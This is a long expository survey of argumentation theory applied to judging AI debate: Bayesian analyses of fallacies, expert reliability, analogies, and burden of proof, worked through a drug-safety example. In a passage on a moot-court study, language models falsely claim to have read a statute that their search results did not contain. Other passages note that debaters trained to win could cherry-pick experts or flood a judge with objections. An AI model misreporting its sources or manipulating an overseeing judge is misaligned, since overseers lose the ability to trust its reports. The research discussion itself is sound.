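In *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, Godden and Zenker (2016) distinguish an argument's force, the change it makes in someone's belief, from its strength, the belief that person ends up with. Suppose a second judge starts 90% sure that drug A is safe. The two-week trial raises this to about 91%, slightly more than the undecided judge reached after hearing about the two-year trial. Judged by the final belief, the poor argument looks as good as the good one, although it hardly changed the judge's belief. A test of whether judges can tell good arguments from poor ones should therefore measure how much each argument changes the judge's belief, or ensure that the judge starts from the same prior each time.

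"God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid, but it has no force because the premise can't raise anyone's belief in the conclusion. Most real circular arguments are less direct. Hahn and Oaksford compare the argument that God exists because the Bible, which is the word of God, says so with a physicist's argument that electrons exist because they leave 3 cm tracks in a cloud chamber. Reading the tracks as signs of electrons presupposes that electrons exist, but the tracks are still good evidence if other explanations of them are unlikely. The Bible's text has many other plausible explanations, so it should usually raise a doubter's belief only slightly.

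### Slippery slopes as probability times utility

The strength of a slippery slope argument depends on how likely the feared outcome is and how bad it would be. Decision theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. Hahn and Oaksford use this to explain why it is silly to oppose a ban on private automatic weapons on the grounds that it is the first step to a communist state. The speaker may find communism dreadful, but the ban is very unlikely to lead to it. A high probability isn't enough either, because the outcome also has to be bad. If legalising cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and the audience for reggae, only the increase in heroin use would be much of a reason against legalising it.

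The same calculation applies to the warning that approving drug A would lead to untested drugs. If that would take five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the warning has about a one-in-three chance of coming true. If untested drugs would do 100 units of harm and the earlier steps would do none, approval has an expected harm of about 33 units. That outweighs a benefit of 20 units but not one of 50.

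A slippery slope argument needs a reason why one step makes the next more likely. *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) reports five experiments on the strength of these arguments, then three more on whether the way people form categories supplies that reason. On this account, someone who puts a borderline case into a category stretches the category and becomes readier to admit the next similar case. For example, a regulator who has counted thin evidence as "enough" may find it easier to accept slightly thinner evidence later. Corner concluded that slippery slope arguments can be rationally persuasive, depending on the probabilities and utilities involved.

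### An expert who may be unreliable

To bring in the source of an argument, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, split each half of the likelihood ratio according to whether the source is reliable:

P(report | claim) = P(report | claim, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The chance of hearing the report if the claim is false is calculated the same way. Suppose a reliable toxicologist calls a safe drug safe 95% of the time and a toxic drug safe 10% of the time, while an unreliable one says "safe" half the time whatever the facts. If the judge is 90% sure that the liver specialist is reliable, the chance that she calls drug A safe is 90.5% if it is safe and 14% if it is toxic. The first chance is about 6.5 times the second, so a judge who started at 50% should become 87% confident that the drug is safe. If the judge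 gives the skin specialist only a 30% chance of being reliable about livers, the ratio for the same endorsement is about 1.7, and the judge's confidence should rise from 50% to only 63%.

Doubt about a source also limits how much its testimony can support a claim. Even if reliable toxicologists never made mistakes, the word of someone with a 30% chance of being reliable would raise an undecided judge's probability for the claim from 0.5 to at most 0.65.

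This method also works when experts contradict each other, which was a problem for the rule that every qualified source is right 95% of the time. If the liver specialist has called the drug safe and the skin specialist then independently calls it toxic, the judge's belief that it is safe should fall from 0.87 to about 0.79.

These figures hold only if nobody picked the expert for her answer, and a debater does pick experts that way. If each toxicologist has a 14% chance of calling a toxic drug safe, a defender who can consult twenty of them independently has a 95% chance of finding at least one who will. The endorsement is then almost as likely if the drug is toxic as if it is safe, so it should barely change the judge's opinion until somebody reports what the other nineteen said.

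### Whether people's ratings follow these factors

Most of the experiments show people a short dialogue and ask how convinced one of the speakers should now be. Oaksford and Hahn used two topics and varied whether the evidence came from one study or fifty, whether it was positive or negative, and how strongly the listener in the dialogue already believed the claim. All three shifted people's answers in the direction the theory predicts.

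Hahn and colleagues repeated the test with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and four new topics, including the privatisation of public transport and the dangers of cloning. They varied the quality of the source instead of the number of studies. A speaker might cite a non-governmental research body or passers-by interviewed on television. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments with the better sources averaged 5.58 and those with the worse sources 3.21. The other effects were statistically significant but small. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while a firmer prior belief raised the average from 4.32 to 4.47.

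If citing passers-by counts as a faulty use of a source, the gap between 5.58 and 3.21 amounts to a discrimination of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is hard to say whether that is good, because the experiment tested the direction of the effect and not how large it should be.

A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, tested the picnic idea on records such as a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Participants gave an average rating of 6.16 to the argument that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as absent, but only 4.00 to the argument that it is missing because the catalogue doesn't list it as present. For two of the other topics, the second kind of argument got the higher rating. People evidently don't always reject arguments with the structure of the ghost example. The experiment didn't separately measure how complete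 people thought each record was, so the explanation by epistemic closure is plausible but untested.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended this work to three textbook fallacies: the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope. From their experiments, they concluded that the Bayesian account of reasoning also applies to argumentation. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the Cardiff ratings, but a model with adjustable parameters can match a pattern without having predicted it.

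*Rational argument, rational inference*, a review of this research, describes two stricter tests. In one, Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen gave people five dialogues in which a speaker condemned something because of its connection with Hitler, such as a transport policy that Hitler had also adopted. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be. They then estimated the proportion of bad policies that Hitler had been responsible for, and the proportion of good ones, and these two estimates formed the likelihood ratio. Predictions from the estimates, with no adjustable parameters, accounted for 92% of the variance in the ratings across topics. The fit is impressive, but it is based on group averages for only five topics, so individual judges may have been much less consistent.

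In the other test, by Harris and Hahn, participants saw a map of a city in which police were looking for a body. Two or three imperfect witnesses had each marked the areas where the body might be. Participants judged how likely it was to be in a particular area, and the Bayesian model accounted for 91% of the variance in their answers. A model in which people average the reports did much worse.

The theory also implies that the effects of source and content should multiply rather than add, since strong evidence is worth more from a reliable source. Hahn and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. In one dialogue, a speaker called a drug safe because one experiment, or fifty experiments, had found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The larger number of experiments and the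 more reliable source each raised the students' ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The same researchers then measured 120 undergraduates' beliefs about an energy drink before and after they read a message about it. The message came from a consumer watchdog or from the spam address, and contained test results, celebrity endorsements or uninformative remarks about bubbles. The endorsements changed beliefs much more when they came from the watchdog. For the test results, the researchers found no significant difference between the two sources. They consider this compatible with their theory, under which the gap between sources can shrink when an argument is very convincing. The finding is less reassuring for debate, because a spammer can invent test results as easily as slogans, and so can a debater whose figures the judge can't check.

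Older evidence suggests that people get the size of the change wrong. In a classic task, an experimenter draws red and blue chips from a bag, and participants estimate how likely each possible mixture is. Their estimates usually move less than Bayes' theorem requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that participants may have distrusted the experimenter, who had often fixed the "random" draws in advance. That would make their caution reasonable, but distrust could explain almost any under-reaction unless a study measures it separately.

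Together, the experiments are good evidence that people can distinguish between arguments of the same form when the relevant fact is stated openly. The dialogue gives the number of studies and the name of the journal, and nobody disputes either. The judge of an AI debate, however, may have to notice that a fact is missing, then decide what to believe after one side supplies it and the other explains it away.

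### Doubts about numbers, priors and procedure

Walton objected that people seldom have exact probabilities for their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that probabilities between 0 and 1 express uncertainty and can be as rough as the occasion allows. Five values might be enough, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain". Varying the numbers also shows whether the conclusion depends on them. The two-year drug trial is much better evidence than the two-week trial whether their selectivity is 0.95 or 0.8. At 0.8, the two-year trial still raises an undecided judge's probability to 0.89, while the two-week trial leaves it at exactly 0.50.

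Priors are harder to defend. A common proposal is to give every possibility equal probability when one knows nothing, but the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose an urn contains white balls and coloured ones, and the coloured ones are half red and half blue. The chance of drawing white is one half if the options are "white" and "coloured", and one third if they are "white", "red" and "blue". Hahn and Oaksford answer that nobody can be completely ignorant about everything, and that the choice of prior matters less as evidence comes in. However, no evidence can move someone whose prior is exactly 0 or 1. People with different priors can also agree on the likelihood ratio, and therefore on how good an argument is.

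A debate with only a few short statements may never supply enough evidence to make the prior unimportant. Two judges could weigh every argument about drug A as the theory requires and still reach opposite verdicts, because one of them began by thinking that drugs of this kind are usually harmful. One verdict would be wrong, even though neither judge made a mistake in weighing the arguments.

Walton also thought that a claim and its denial can both be plausible, whereas their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. In his example, a small man accuses a large man of assault. It is implausible that the small man would attack someone who could easily beat him, and equally implausible that the large man would attack him in front of witnesses. Hahn and Oaksford see only conflicting evidence here, which a court must combine into a single judgement. They point out that someone who knew that exactly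 one of the men was guilty, but gave a probability of 0.6 to one man's guilt and 0.5 to the other's, would pay $11 for a pair of bets certain to return $10.

Critics also object that the calculation misses procedural wrongs, such as shouting an opponent down or refusing to answer a fair question. Hahn and Oaksford accept that a discussion needs rules against these, partly because a silenced speaker may have had the best argument, but they deny that such rules can replace an assessment of content. As Corner notes, a speaker could cite the Bible or the cloud chamber at the same point in a conversation, and one argument would still be far stronger. The two kinds of standard seem complementary. In AI debate, designers can enforce turn-taking and length limits automatically, but the judge still has to assess the content.

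### Combining schemes with probability

Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, think that a complete theory needs both argument schemes and probability. Schemes identify the facts that matter, but they offer no way to combine several partly satisfactory answers to their critical questions, and an irrelevant reason can meet their requirements if these are taken literally. For example, the argument from sign requires that B is generally true when A is true. If B is nearly always true, any A meets this requirement, so "The sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk" qualifies, even though its likelihood ratio is 1, which means that the reason gives the conclusion no support.

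Hahn and Hornikx show how the answer to a critical question about other explanations can measurably change the probability of a conclusion. In their example, rain has a prior probability of 0.1, and seeing a wet lawn raises it to 0.49. Discovering that the sprinkler is on lowers it to 0.11, because the sprinkler would account for the wet lawn. If the sprinkler didn't affect how wet the lawn was, discovering that it was on would leave the probability of rain practically unchanged.

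For expert opinion, they use a network of linked probabilities that covers all six of Walton's questions. It treats the expert's competence, her honesty, the evidence she relied on and the reports of other experts separately. Her qualifications are evidence of her competence, so once the judge knows she is competent, they add nothing. This gives the judge a principled reason to stop a critic who keeps asking about them. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) builds a similar network from a reconstructed version of Walton's questions.

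In such a network, several weak considerations can together outweigh a strong one, which is impossible if the judge must accept or reject each argument as a whole. But somebody has to supply a probability for every link, and in a debate the two sides would dispute those numbers as readily as they dispute the facts.

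## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

When the critic says that the related drug B caused damage, it offers one case as evidence about another. General rules work poorly for such arguments. Lumer found nearly all of Walton's schemes for analogy hard to repair. To put a probability on the critic's argument, a judge must first know which similarities between the two drugs matter.

Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, gives what is probably the most widely accepted version of the scheme. With P standing for any claim, it runs:

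- Similarity premise: the source case is generally similar to the target case.
- Base premise: P is true in the source case.
- Conclusion: P is true in the target case.

Here drug B is the source, drug A is the target, and P is the claim that the drug damages the liver. The scheme has three critical questions. Do the cases differ in ways that undermine the similarity? Is P the right conclusion to draw about the source? Is there a third case, also similar to the source, that calls for a different conclusion? The second question is easy to overlook. If the injured patients on B were all heavy drinkers, B may not have harmed their livers, in which case the critic can't use their injuries to argue that A damages the liver.

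The word "similar" is a problem because any two drugs are similar in some respects, which makes the first premise almost always true. To answer the critical questions, the judge has to look for differences that undermine the similarity, but the questions include no method for recognising one.

### Why counting similarities fails

Walton notes that the leading logic textbooks use another scheme, in which two things share several attributes, one has a further attribute, and so the other probably has it too. In an example from Patrick Hurley's textbook, Lucy expects that the Chevrolet she wants to buy will use little fuel, because Tom's Chevrolet does. Both cars have padded steering wheels, vinyl upholstery, tinted windows and white paint, none of which affects fuel consumption. Similar weight, body shape and tyres would strengthen her argument, and a turbocharger on only one car would weaken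 it.

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) tests a similar rule, under which support rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. This rule counts some irrelevant similarities as support. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", said of line segments. In both cases, if one item matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, and the rule would count the shared logic as some support for the absurd conclusion that line segments of the same length do so too.

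The number of similarities also depends on who lists them. The critic can say only that A and B treat the same illness, or can turn that one similarity into four by adding that the same doctors prescribe them to the same patients in the same clinics.

Textbooks supply further guidelines, but these can conflict. Two standard ones are that a modest conclusion is easier to support and that ignorance about the cases weakens an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. The logician Susan Stebbing found this argument suggestive because its conclusion was modest, but Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

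### What has to connect the two cases

John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics, called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, arranged such features in two columns. For the two drugs, part of her table might look like this:

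| | Drug B (source) | Drug A (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Contains a certain chemical group | Contains the same group |
| Negative analogy | Usual daily dose of 500 mg | Usual daily dose of 50 mg |
| Neutral analogy | Harmed older patients most | Nobody has compared age groups |
| Point in dispute | Damaged the liver | ? |

People who count similarities compare the two cases only across the rows. Hesse also looked down the columns to see how the features of a single case are connected. She required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. If the chemical group had nothing to do with B's damage, finding it in A is no evidence that A does the same damage. She also required that the two cases share some observable properties, and that nobody has shown the target to lack a property or cause that is essential in the source.

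The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds these conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as giving light and melting metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, but they went together so regularly that his argument was still good. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion. The tenfold difference in dose may matter a great deal to whether A harms the liver, but not at all to whether it contains the chemical group.

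In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Her theory gives more weight to relations that belong to a connected system than to isolated facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the sun attracts a planet and is far more massive, and together these two facts cause the planet to orbit. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system should carry over that whole arrangement before an unconnected fact such as the sun's colour. The steps from B's chemical group to a toxic by-product to dying liver cells form a connected system of this kind.

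An analogy with a close structural match can still make a weak argument. For example, one could argue that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, despite the poorer match. A judge impressed by detailed parallels would wrongly favor the argument for life on Mars today, and a language model can easily produce such parallels.

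Paul Bartha, another philosopher of science, starts from the source and sets two requirements. The first is a prior association, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The second is a potential for generalisation, which means there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target and no known difference that would break it. The connection need not be causal. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. On Bartha's account, a mathematician should check whether everything the proof about rectangles relies on also holds in three dimensions.

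Bartha meant his model to reflect exchanges between an advocate and a critic of an analogy, so it suits debate. The side that draws the analogy has to state the connection, and the other side has to find something that the connection requires but the target lacks.

Analogies between drugs have sometimes worked. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing whether compounds chemically similar to morphine relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on animals and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his analogy is best read as showing that the idea deserved a test, rather than that it was probably true. The judge of the drug A debate should make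 the same distinction, because B's record may be an excellent reason to test A's effect on the liver and still leave it more likely than not that A is safe.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad, because each good one depends on particular facts about its subject. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that there were mountains there, because sunlight strikes mountain tops on Earth in the same way. His inference was justified because light and shadow behave alike in both places. The encyclopedia replies that Norton's view leaves no usable criteria for most analogies. Bartha's requirements do give a judge questions to ask, but Norton is right that the answers have to come from facts about the subject, such as its chemistry.

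### Predicting a fact and asking for equal treatment

*Analogies and Missing Premises* (Govier, 1989) distinguishes inductive analogies, which use a real case to predict a fact about another, from a priori analogies, which people use to argue that relevantly similar cases should be treated the same way, not to predict anything.

An inductive analogy needs an accurate account of the source case. Campaigners who argue that citizens can abolish war, as they abolished slavery, rely on the claim that citizens' movements did much to end slavery. Their argument also requires war to resemble slavery in the respects that made those movements effective.

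The source of an a priori analogy can be imaginary without weakening the argument. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to suppose that music lovers had kidnapped them and connected their kidneys to a dying violinist for nine months. If the captive may disconnect the violinist, Thomson argued, a pregnant woman may end her pregnancy, even if the fetus is a person. An opponent has to find a morally relevant difference between the two cases. Walton mentions one possibility, that the captive had no say in the matter, which would limit the argument to pregnancies the woman did not choose, such as those caused by rape.

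Courts often argue in this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle, partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. Another court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not protect a workman injured by a defective crane, who had been able to inspect it and knew about the defects. The reason for the first ruling determined which differences mattered in the later cases, much as the cause of B's damage determines which differences matter between B and A.

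Suppose the critic argues that the regulator withdrew B after three reports of injury and should therefore withdraw A, which has also had three. This demand for equal treatment might be fair, but it doesn't show that A caused any of the injuries. A judge deciding whether A damages the liver should therefore give the argument no weight.

Any a priori analogy becomes deductively valid if one adds the premise that everything with the shared features deserves the same verdict. The source case is then unnecessary, because the conclusion follows from the general premise and the facts about the target. Govier also agrees with the philosopher Stephen Barker that the general premise is often more doubtful than the conclusion. Derek Allen had objected that logic determines an argument's hidden premises, however doubtful they are. Govier replies that working out what someone left unsaid is a matter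 of interpretation, and a charitable interpreter avoids adding implausible claims. On this view, a judge should not reject an analogy merely because the debater can't state a rule without exceptions, though the debater still has to say which shared features matter.

### Drug B, argued twice

The critic opens both versions of the exchange with the same sentence: "The related drug B caused damage." In the sound version, A and B share a chemical group that the liver turns into a toxic by-product, which injured the patients who took B. In the faulty version, both drugs treat arthritis, but A lacks the chemical group that made B harmful.

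Suppose 5% of all drugs damage the liver, as do 6% of arthritis drugs and 60% of drugs with the chemical group. A judge who knows nothing else about A should raise the estimated chance that it damages the liver from 5% to 6% on learning only that it treats arthritis, but to 60% on learning only that it contains the group.

The judge should therefore ask what "related" means and how the shared feature led to B's damage. A judge with no training in chemistry can tell whether the critic has answered, but will need an expert or a published study to check whether the liver really turns the group into that by-product, or whether something else injured B's patients. The judge also shouldn't dismiss a shared therapeutic class on principle. If B had harmed the liver through the action that relieves arthritis, another drug that acts the same way would be under suspicion.

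In the sound version, the defender now objects that patients take a tenth as much of A as they took of B. The objection is serious, since a smaller dose usually produces less of the by-product. The critic replies that the difference in dose is irrelevant, because B also injured patients who took only 50 mg a day. The judge should check that the reply addresses the dose and explains why the lower dose doesn't make A safe. A non-expert can read the figures for B if the critic quotes them, but is unlikely to know whether 50 mg of A yields as much by-product as 50 mg of B, or even to think of asking.

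In the faulty version, the defender points out that A lacks the harmful group. The critic again replies that the difference is irrelevant, and adds that doctors prescribe both drugs to the same patients for the same number of years. A careful non-expert can see that this lengthens the list of similarities without connecting any of them to liver damage. Judging is harder when the critic falsely insists that A does contain the group, because the judge can't tell which side is right until one produces a source that the other accepts.

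Next, the defender offers a counter-analogy: "The related drug C has been in use for ten years and has harmed nobody." Walton's third critical question is about a case that resembles the source (drug B), whereas his diagram of a counter-analogy shows one that resembles the target (drug A). A harmless drug that resembles B gives reason to doubt the critic's explanation of why B was dangerous, while one that resembles A is direct evidence that A is safe.

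Suppose that in the sound version C contains the chemical group, and so resembles both A and B. The critic answers that an extra atom in C stops the liver from forming the by-product, and that A has no such atom. If this is true, the counter-analogy fails Bartha's second requirement and the argument from B stands. The judge should ask about C what it asked about B, including whether anyone tested the livers of patients who took C. A non-expert can't tell what the extra atom does and has reason to be wary, because a debater can defend almost any failed comparison by claiming a new difference. An explanation that chemists published before the debate deserves more trust than one that first appears in the critic's reply.

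In the faulty version, C is just another arthritis drug. C resembles A as closely as B does, so citing it is a fair answer to the critic. If being an arthritis drug were enough to condemn A, it would also be enough to clear A. But C doesn't show that A is safe, and the judge should end up about as confident in A's safety as before the exchange.

### Whether judges catch false comparisons

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether language models notice comparisons like the faulty one. The models played US Supreme Court justices questioning lawyers, as a form of legal training. For each test, the researchers took a lawyer's opening statement and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a justice's question and a reply from the lawyer that contained one of ten kinds of error. One kind was the false comparison, which treats two things as equivalent because of superficial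 similarities and ignores relevant differences. People reviewed all 176 examples. The simulated justice then responded, and a separate model, given an explanation of the planted error, decided whether the response challenged it.

The best simulated justices caught more than 80% of the errors in seven of the ten categories. All of them had trouble with unrepresentative samples and with arguments that confuse absolute numbers with percentages. Zhang and colleagues don't single out false comparisons as easy or hard. The categories average about 18 examples each, so one example changes a typical category's rate by five or six percentage points.

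Simulated justices did better when they were instructed to call out even the smallest logical errors. But every reply in the test contained an error, so the test could not measure whether those instructions also made the justices object to sound replies. In a separate test, the justices missed much larger faults, objecting less than 10% of the time when a lawyer conceded the case to the other side.

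The researchers also varied whether the models could look things up. Access to the case documents helped them catch misstatements of the law, but adding web search did not reliably improve their performance on any kind of error. Sometimes a model claimed to have read a statute when its search results did not contain the relevant text. A model judging the drug A debate could likewise claim to have read a study of B's chemistry when the relevant text was not in its search results.

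The experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen on comparisons with Hitler offers some indirect evidence about human judges. Participants' ratings followed how strongly they linked Hitler with bad policies, which is close to applying Bartha's first requirement. But they already had beliefs about Hitler, whereas most people have none about which chemical groups damage the liver.

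## Burden-of-proof moves, silence and arguments too tangled to refute

When the judge cannot follow the chemistry, each debater has an incentive to argue that the other side should have supplied the missing facts. The defender of drug A does this by saying, "My opponent has not produced one case." Whether this is sound depends on what each side was required to show at that point in the debate. A debater may also claim that the opponent has found no flaw in an argument. The failure to find one can be strong evidence that the argument is sound or almost none, depending on how hard a flaw would have been to find.

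### Three burdens with one name

Two specialists in law and artificial intelligence, Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, call the legal concept "notoriously complex and ambiguous". Lawyers use the one name for three different burdens. A set of slides by Prakken and Sartor (2018), *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, defines each by who would lose, and when:

- Burden of production: the side that bears it loses the point if nobody offers any evidence for it.
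- Burden of persuasion: the side that bears it loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end.
- Tactical burden: this falls on whichever side would probably lose the point if the debate stopped now.

Suppose the judge has ruled that the defender must show drug A is safe. The defender then bears the burden of persuasion from start to finish, and must also produce some evidence. Once the defender cites a two-year trial that found no damage, the critic would lose if the debate stopped there, so the tactical burden passes to the critic. If the critic replies that half the patients dropped out of the trial, the tactical burden passes back to the defender. A defender who announces that "the burden is now on my opponent" may be right about the tactical burden, but the announcement is misleading if the judge takes it to mean that the critic must now prove the drug is harmful.

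*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), summarising Prakken and Sartor's work, notes that the burden of persuasion also comes with a standard of proof. This standard can be expressed as a probability. If clearing a toxic drug would be nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the judge should clear drug A only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.9. The liver specialist's endorsement brought an undecided judge to 0.87, so the judge should consider the drug probably safe but not clear it. A judge who only has to pick the more likely answer should use a threshold of 0.5. With a higher threshold, the critic would win some debates in which the defender is probably right, and training would reward the critic for those wins.

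Theorists disagree about how far legal rules on burden of proof apply outside the courts, according to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010). Walton's critical questions are one way to extend them. *In memoriam Douglas N. Walton* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2020) describes the questions as a way to allocate burdens within a dialogue, since some oblige the defender to give support and others oblige the critic to prove an exception.

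### When a burden properly moves

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst based their theory of fallacies, pragma-dialectics, on duties of this kind. It describes an ideal "critical discussion" in which two people try to resolve a difference of opinion. They state their difference, agree on roles and common ground, argue, and draw a conclusion. Rules govern each stage, and a fallacy is a move that breaks one of them. Boudry and colleagues criticised this theory with the example of televised presidential debates. Its defenders van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels hold in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009) that a good rule must help people settle disagreements and be acceptable to ordinary arguers.

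Anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked. Suppose A says that journalists are becoming less objective, B asks why, and A tells B to explain why journalists are as objective as ever. B has only expressed doubt, but A is asking B to defend a claim B never made, and has offered no support for A's own. Even if B takes up the challenge and fails, A's claim is still unsupported.

Speakers can also evade the burden of proof without shifting it to someone else. They may present the claim as self-evident, vouch for it personally, or word it so that nothing counts as a counterexample. For example, someone who holds that people are "essentially" warlike can dismiss every peaceful person as a superficial exception. A Dutch politician used none of these devices in 1981 when he suggested that bank robberies had paid for squatters' protests. He admitted that he could not prove it and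 said that finding out was not his responsibility.

Several circumstances release a speaker from the burden of proof. The parties may agree that the doubter will argue the case as devil's advocate. Van Eemeren's chapter *The Opening Stage*, in the 2009 book, adds two more. A speaker need not repeat a defence that the same opponent has already heard, if nothing has changed since, and need not argue with someone who refuses to commit to anything or follow the rules. Accusations are another exception. A woman whose fiancé says she has cheated on him can hardly prove that she has not, so she may leave the proof to him, but she still has to answer the evidence he brings.

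A drug maker is rarely in her position, because it can run trials. So a defender who says "You can't prove a negative" about liver damage is claiming an exemption that doesn't apply.

When both sides have taken a position, pragma-dialectics requires each to defend its own. They only have to settle who goes first, and a natural choice is the side that proposes a change or attacks a common belief. *I Don’t Have Anything To Prove Here*, a conference paper from the same research programme, treats it as a fallacy for the other side to claim that going second exempts it from defending its position, as when someone says, "You want the change, so I have nothing to prove."

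### How ordinary people rate these moves

Researchers on this programme spent almost 15 years testing whether people without training in argumentation accept its rules. In the experiment on shifting the burden, 39 students read 48 three-turn dialogues, 36 of which contained a fallacy, and rated how reasonable the last turn was. In a typical dialogue, one speaker called the other's friend sneaky and, when asked why, replied, "Explain to me why he isn't then." Another 32 students rated dialogues in which the speaker evaded the burden with phrases like "That speaks for itself." Both experiments included two kinds of personal attack for comparison. The averages below are on a seven-point scale, where higher means more reasonable.

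| Last turn of the dialogue | Shifting experiment | Evading experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts or evades the burden of proof | 2.37 | 3.04 |
| Attacks the opponent directly | 2.75 | 3.18 |
| Accuses the opponent of inconsistency | 3.78 | 4.23 |
| Breaks no rule | 4.51 | 4.68 |

The students' explanations suggest that they objected to more than the rudeness of ignoring a request for reasons. About three quarters of those who gave written reasons in the first experiment could say roughly what was wrong with shifting the burden of proof. In a repeat of the second experiment, 47 students gave 301 explanations for their ratings of evasive replies. Van Eemeren traces 52.1% of these explanations to the duty to defend a claim and only 5.3% to politeness, while 35.5% were impossible to interpret.

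The gap between the burden fallacies and the sound moves is large, but it does not measure discrimination as defined earlier, because the sound dialogues contained ordinary argument rather than legitimate refusals to argue. The researchers acknowledge that phrases like "you prove it then" also draw attention to the fault. A debater trained to win would avoid such phrases.

*I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) comes closer to a fair test. Its 70 participants, Dutch pupils aged 17 and 18, read 16 dialogues in which the last speaker refused to prove anything and told the other side to do so. The refusal was sound in the four dialogues where the speaker was answering an accusation, and faulty in the other twelve, where both sides had taken a position. The pupils rated the accused's refusal about as reasonable as ordinary sound moves, which averaged almost 5.7 out of 7, and judged the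 faulty refusals unreasonable. They were more lenient when the speaker was defending the status quo or a common belief, although the theory makes no such exception.

This is good evidence that people can tell sound from faulty uses of one argument form. But the evidence is limited because there were only four accusations, and their topics differed from those of the faulty refusals. The pupils could also rely on the familiar maxim that the accused is innocent until proven guilty, and a judge deciding who must produce liver data has no such maxim to use. Ratings of reasonableness also don't show that anyone would reach a more accurate verdict.

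### Debate formats as allocations of burden

The designers of an AI debate can largely settle in advance who bears the burden of proof. In the format that Irving and colleagues proposed, each system supports its own answer, and neither answer wins by default. If one system has to argue that drug A damages the liver and the other that it doesn't, both have a claim to defend, and either may fairly point out that the other has offered no evidence. When the evidence is balanced, the judge can only rely on how likely each answer seemed before the debate, or choose at random.

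The alternative is to have one system propose an answer and the other challenge it. The proposer then bears the burden of persuasion, and the critic only needs to raise a doubt that the proposer can't remove. If the defender is the proposer, "My opponent has not produced one case" is a faulty move, because the critic had no obligation to produce one. The same sentence can therefore be sound in one format and faulty in the other, even when the facts about the drug are the same, so a judge needs to know which format is in use to evaluate it.

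Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, recommend the unequal arrangement for experiments. They observe that in much of the existing work the two debaters differ only in who speaks first. Unequal roles also suit open-ended tasks such as writing software, where there may be no rival answer to assign to the second system. (A later section reports how accurate judges are when a critic challenges a proposer.)

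### Instructions that penalise silence

Many human debating competitions treat a point as conceded if the other side doesn't answer it, and some AI debates use the same rule. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten language models, mainly to measure how confident the debaters were of winning. They also had a panel of six AI judges pick winners. In the prompt, they told debaters that the judge would expect a reply to every major opposing argument, would discount replies left until the last speech, and would apply the rule "Dropped arguments are considered conceded."

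Such a rule stops a debater from ignoring an awkward fact, but it also rewards a critic for raising many objections. If the critic raises ten and the defender has room to answer four, the critic wins the other six points even if they are all worthless. The defender left those six unanswered for lack of space, so the judge can learn little about drug A from the silence.

The rule that every unmentioned consideration counts as conceded fits especially badly with the original idea of debate, in which each side pursues only its best line of attack. That narrow focus lets a weak judge follow a debate between strong systems, and the rule would undo it.

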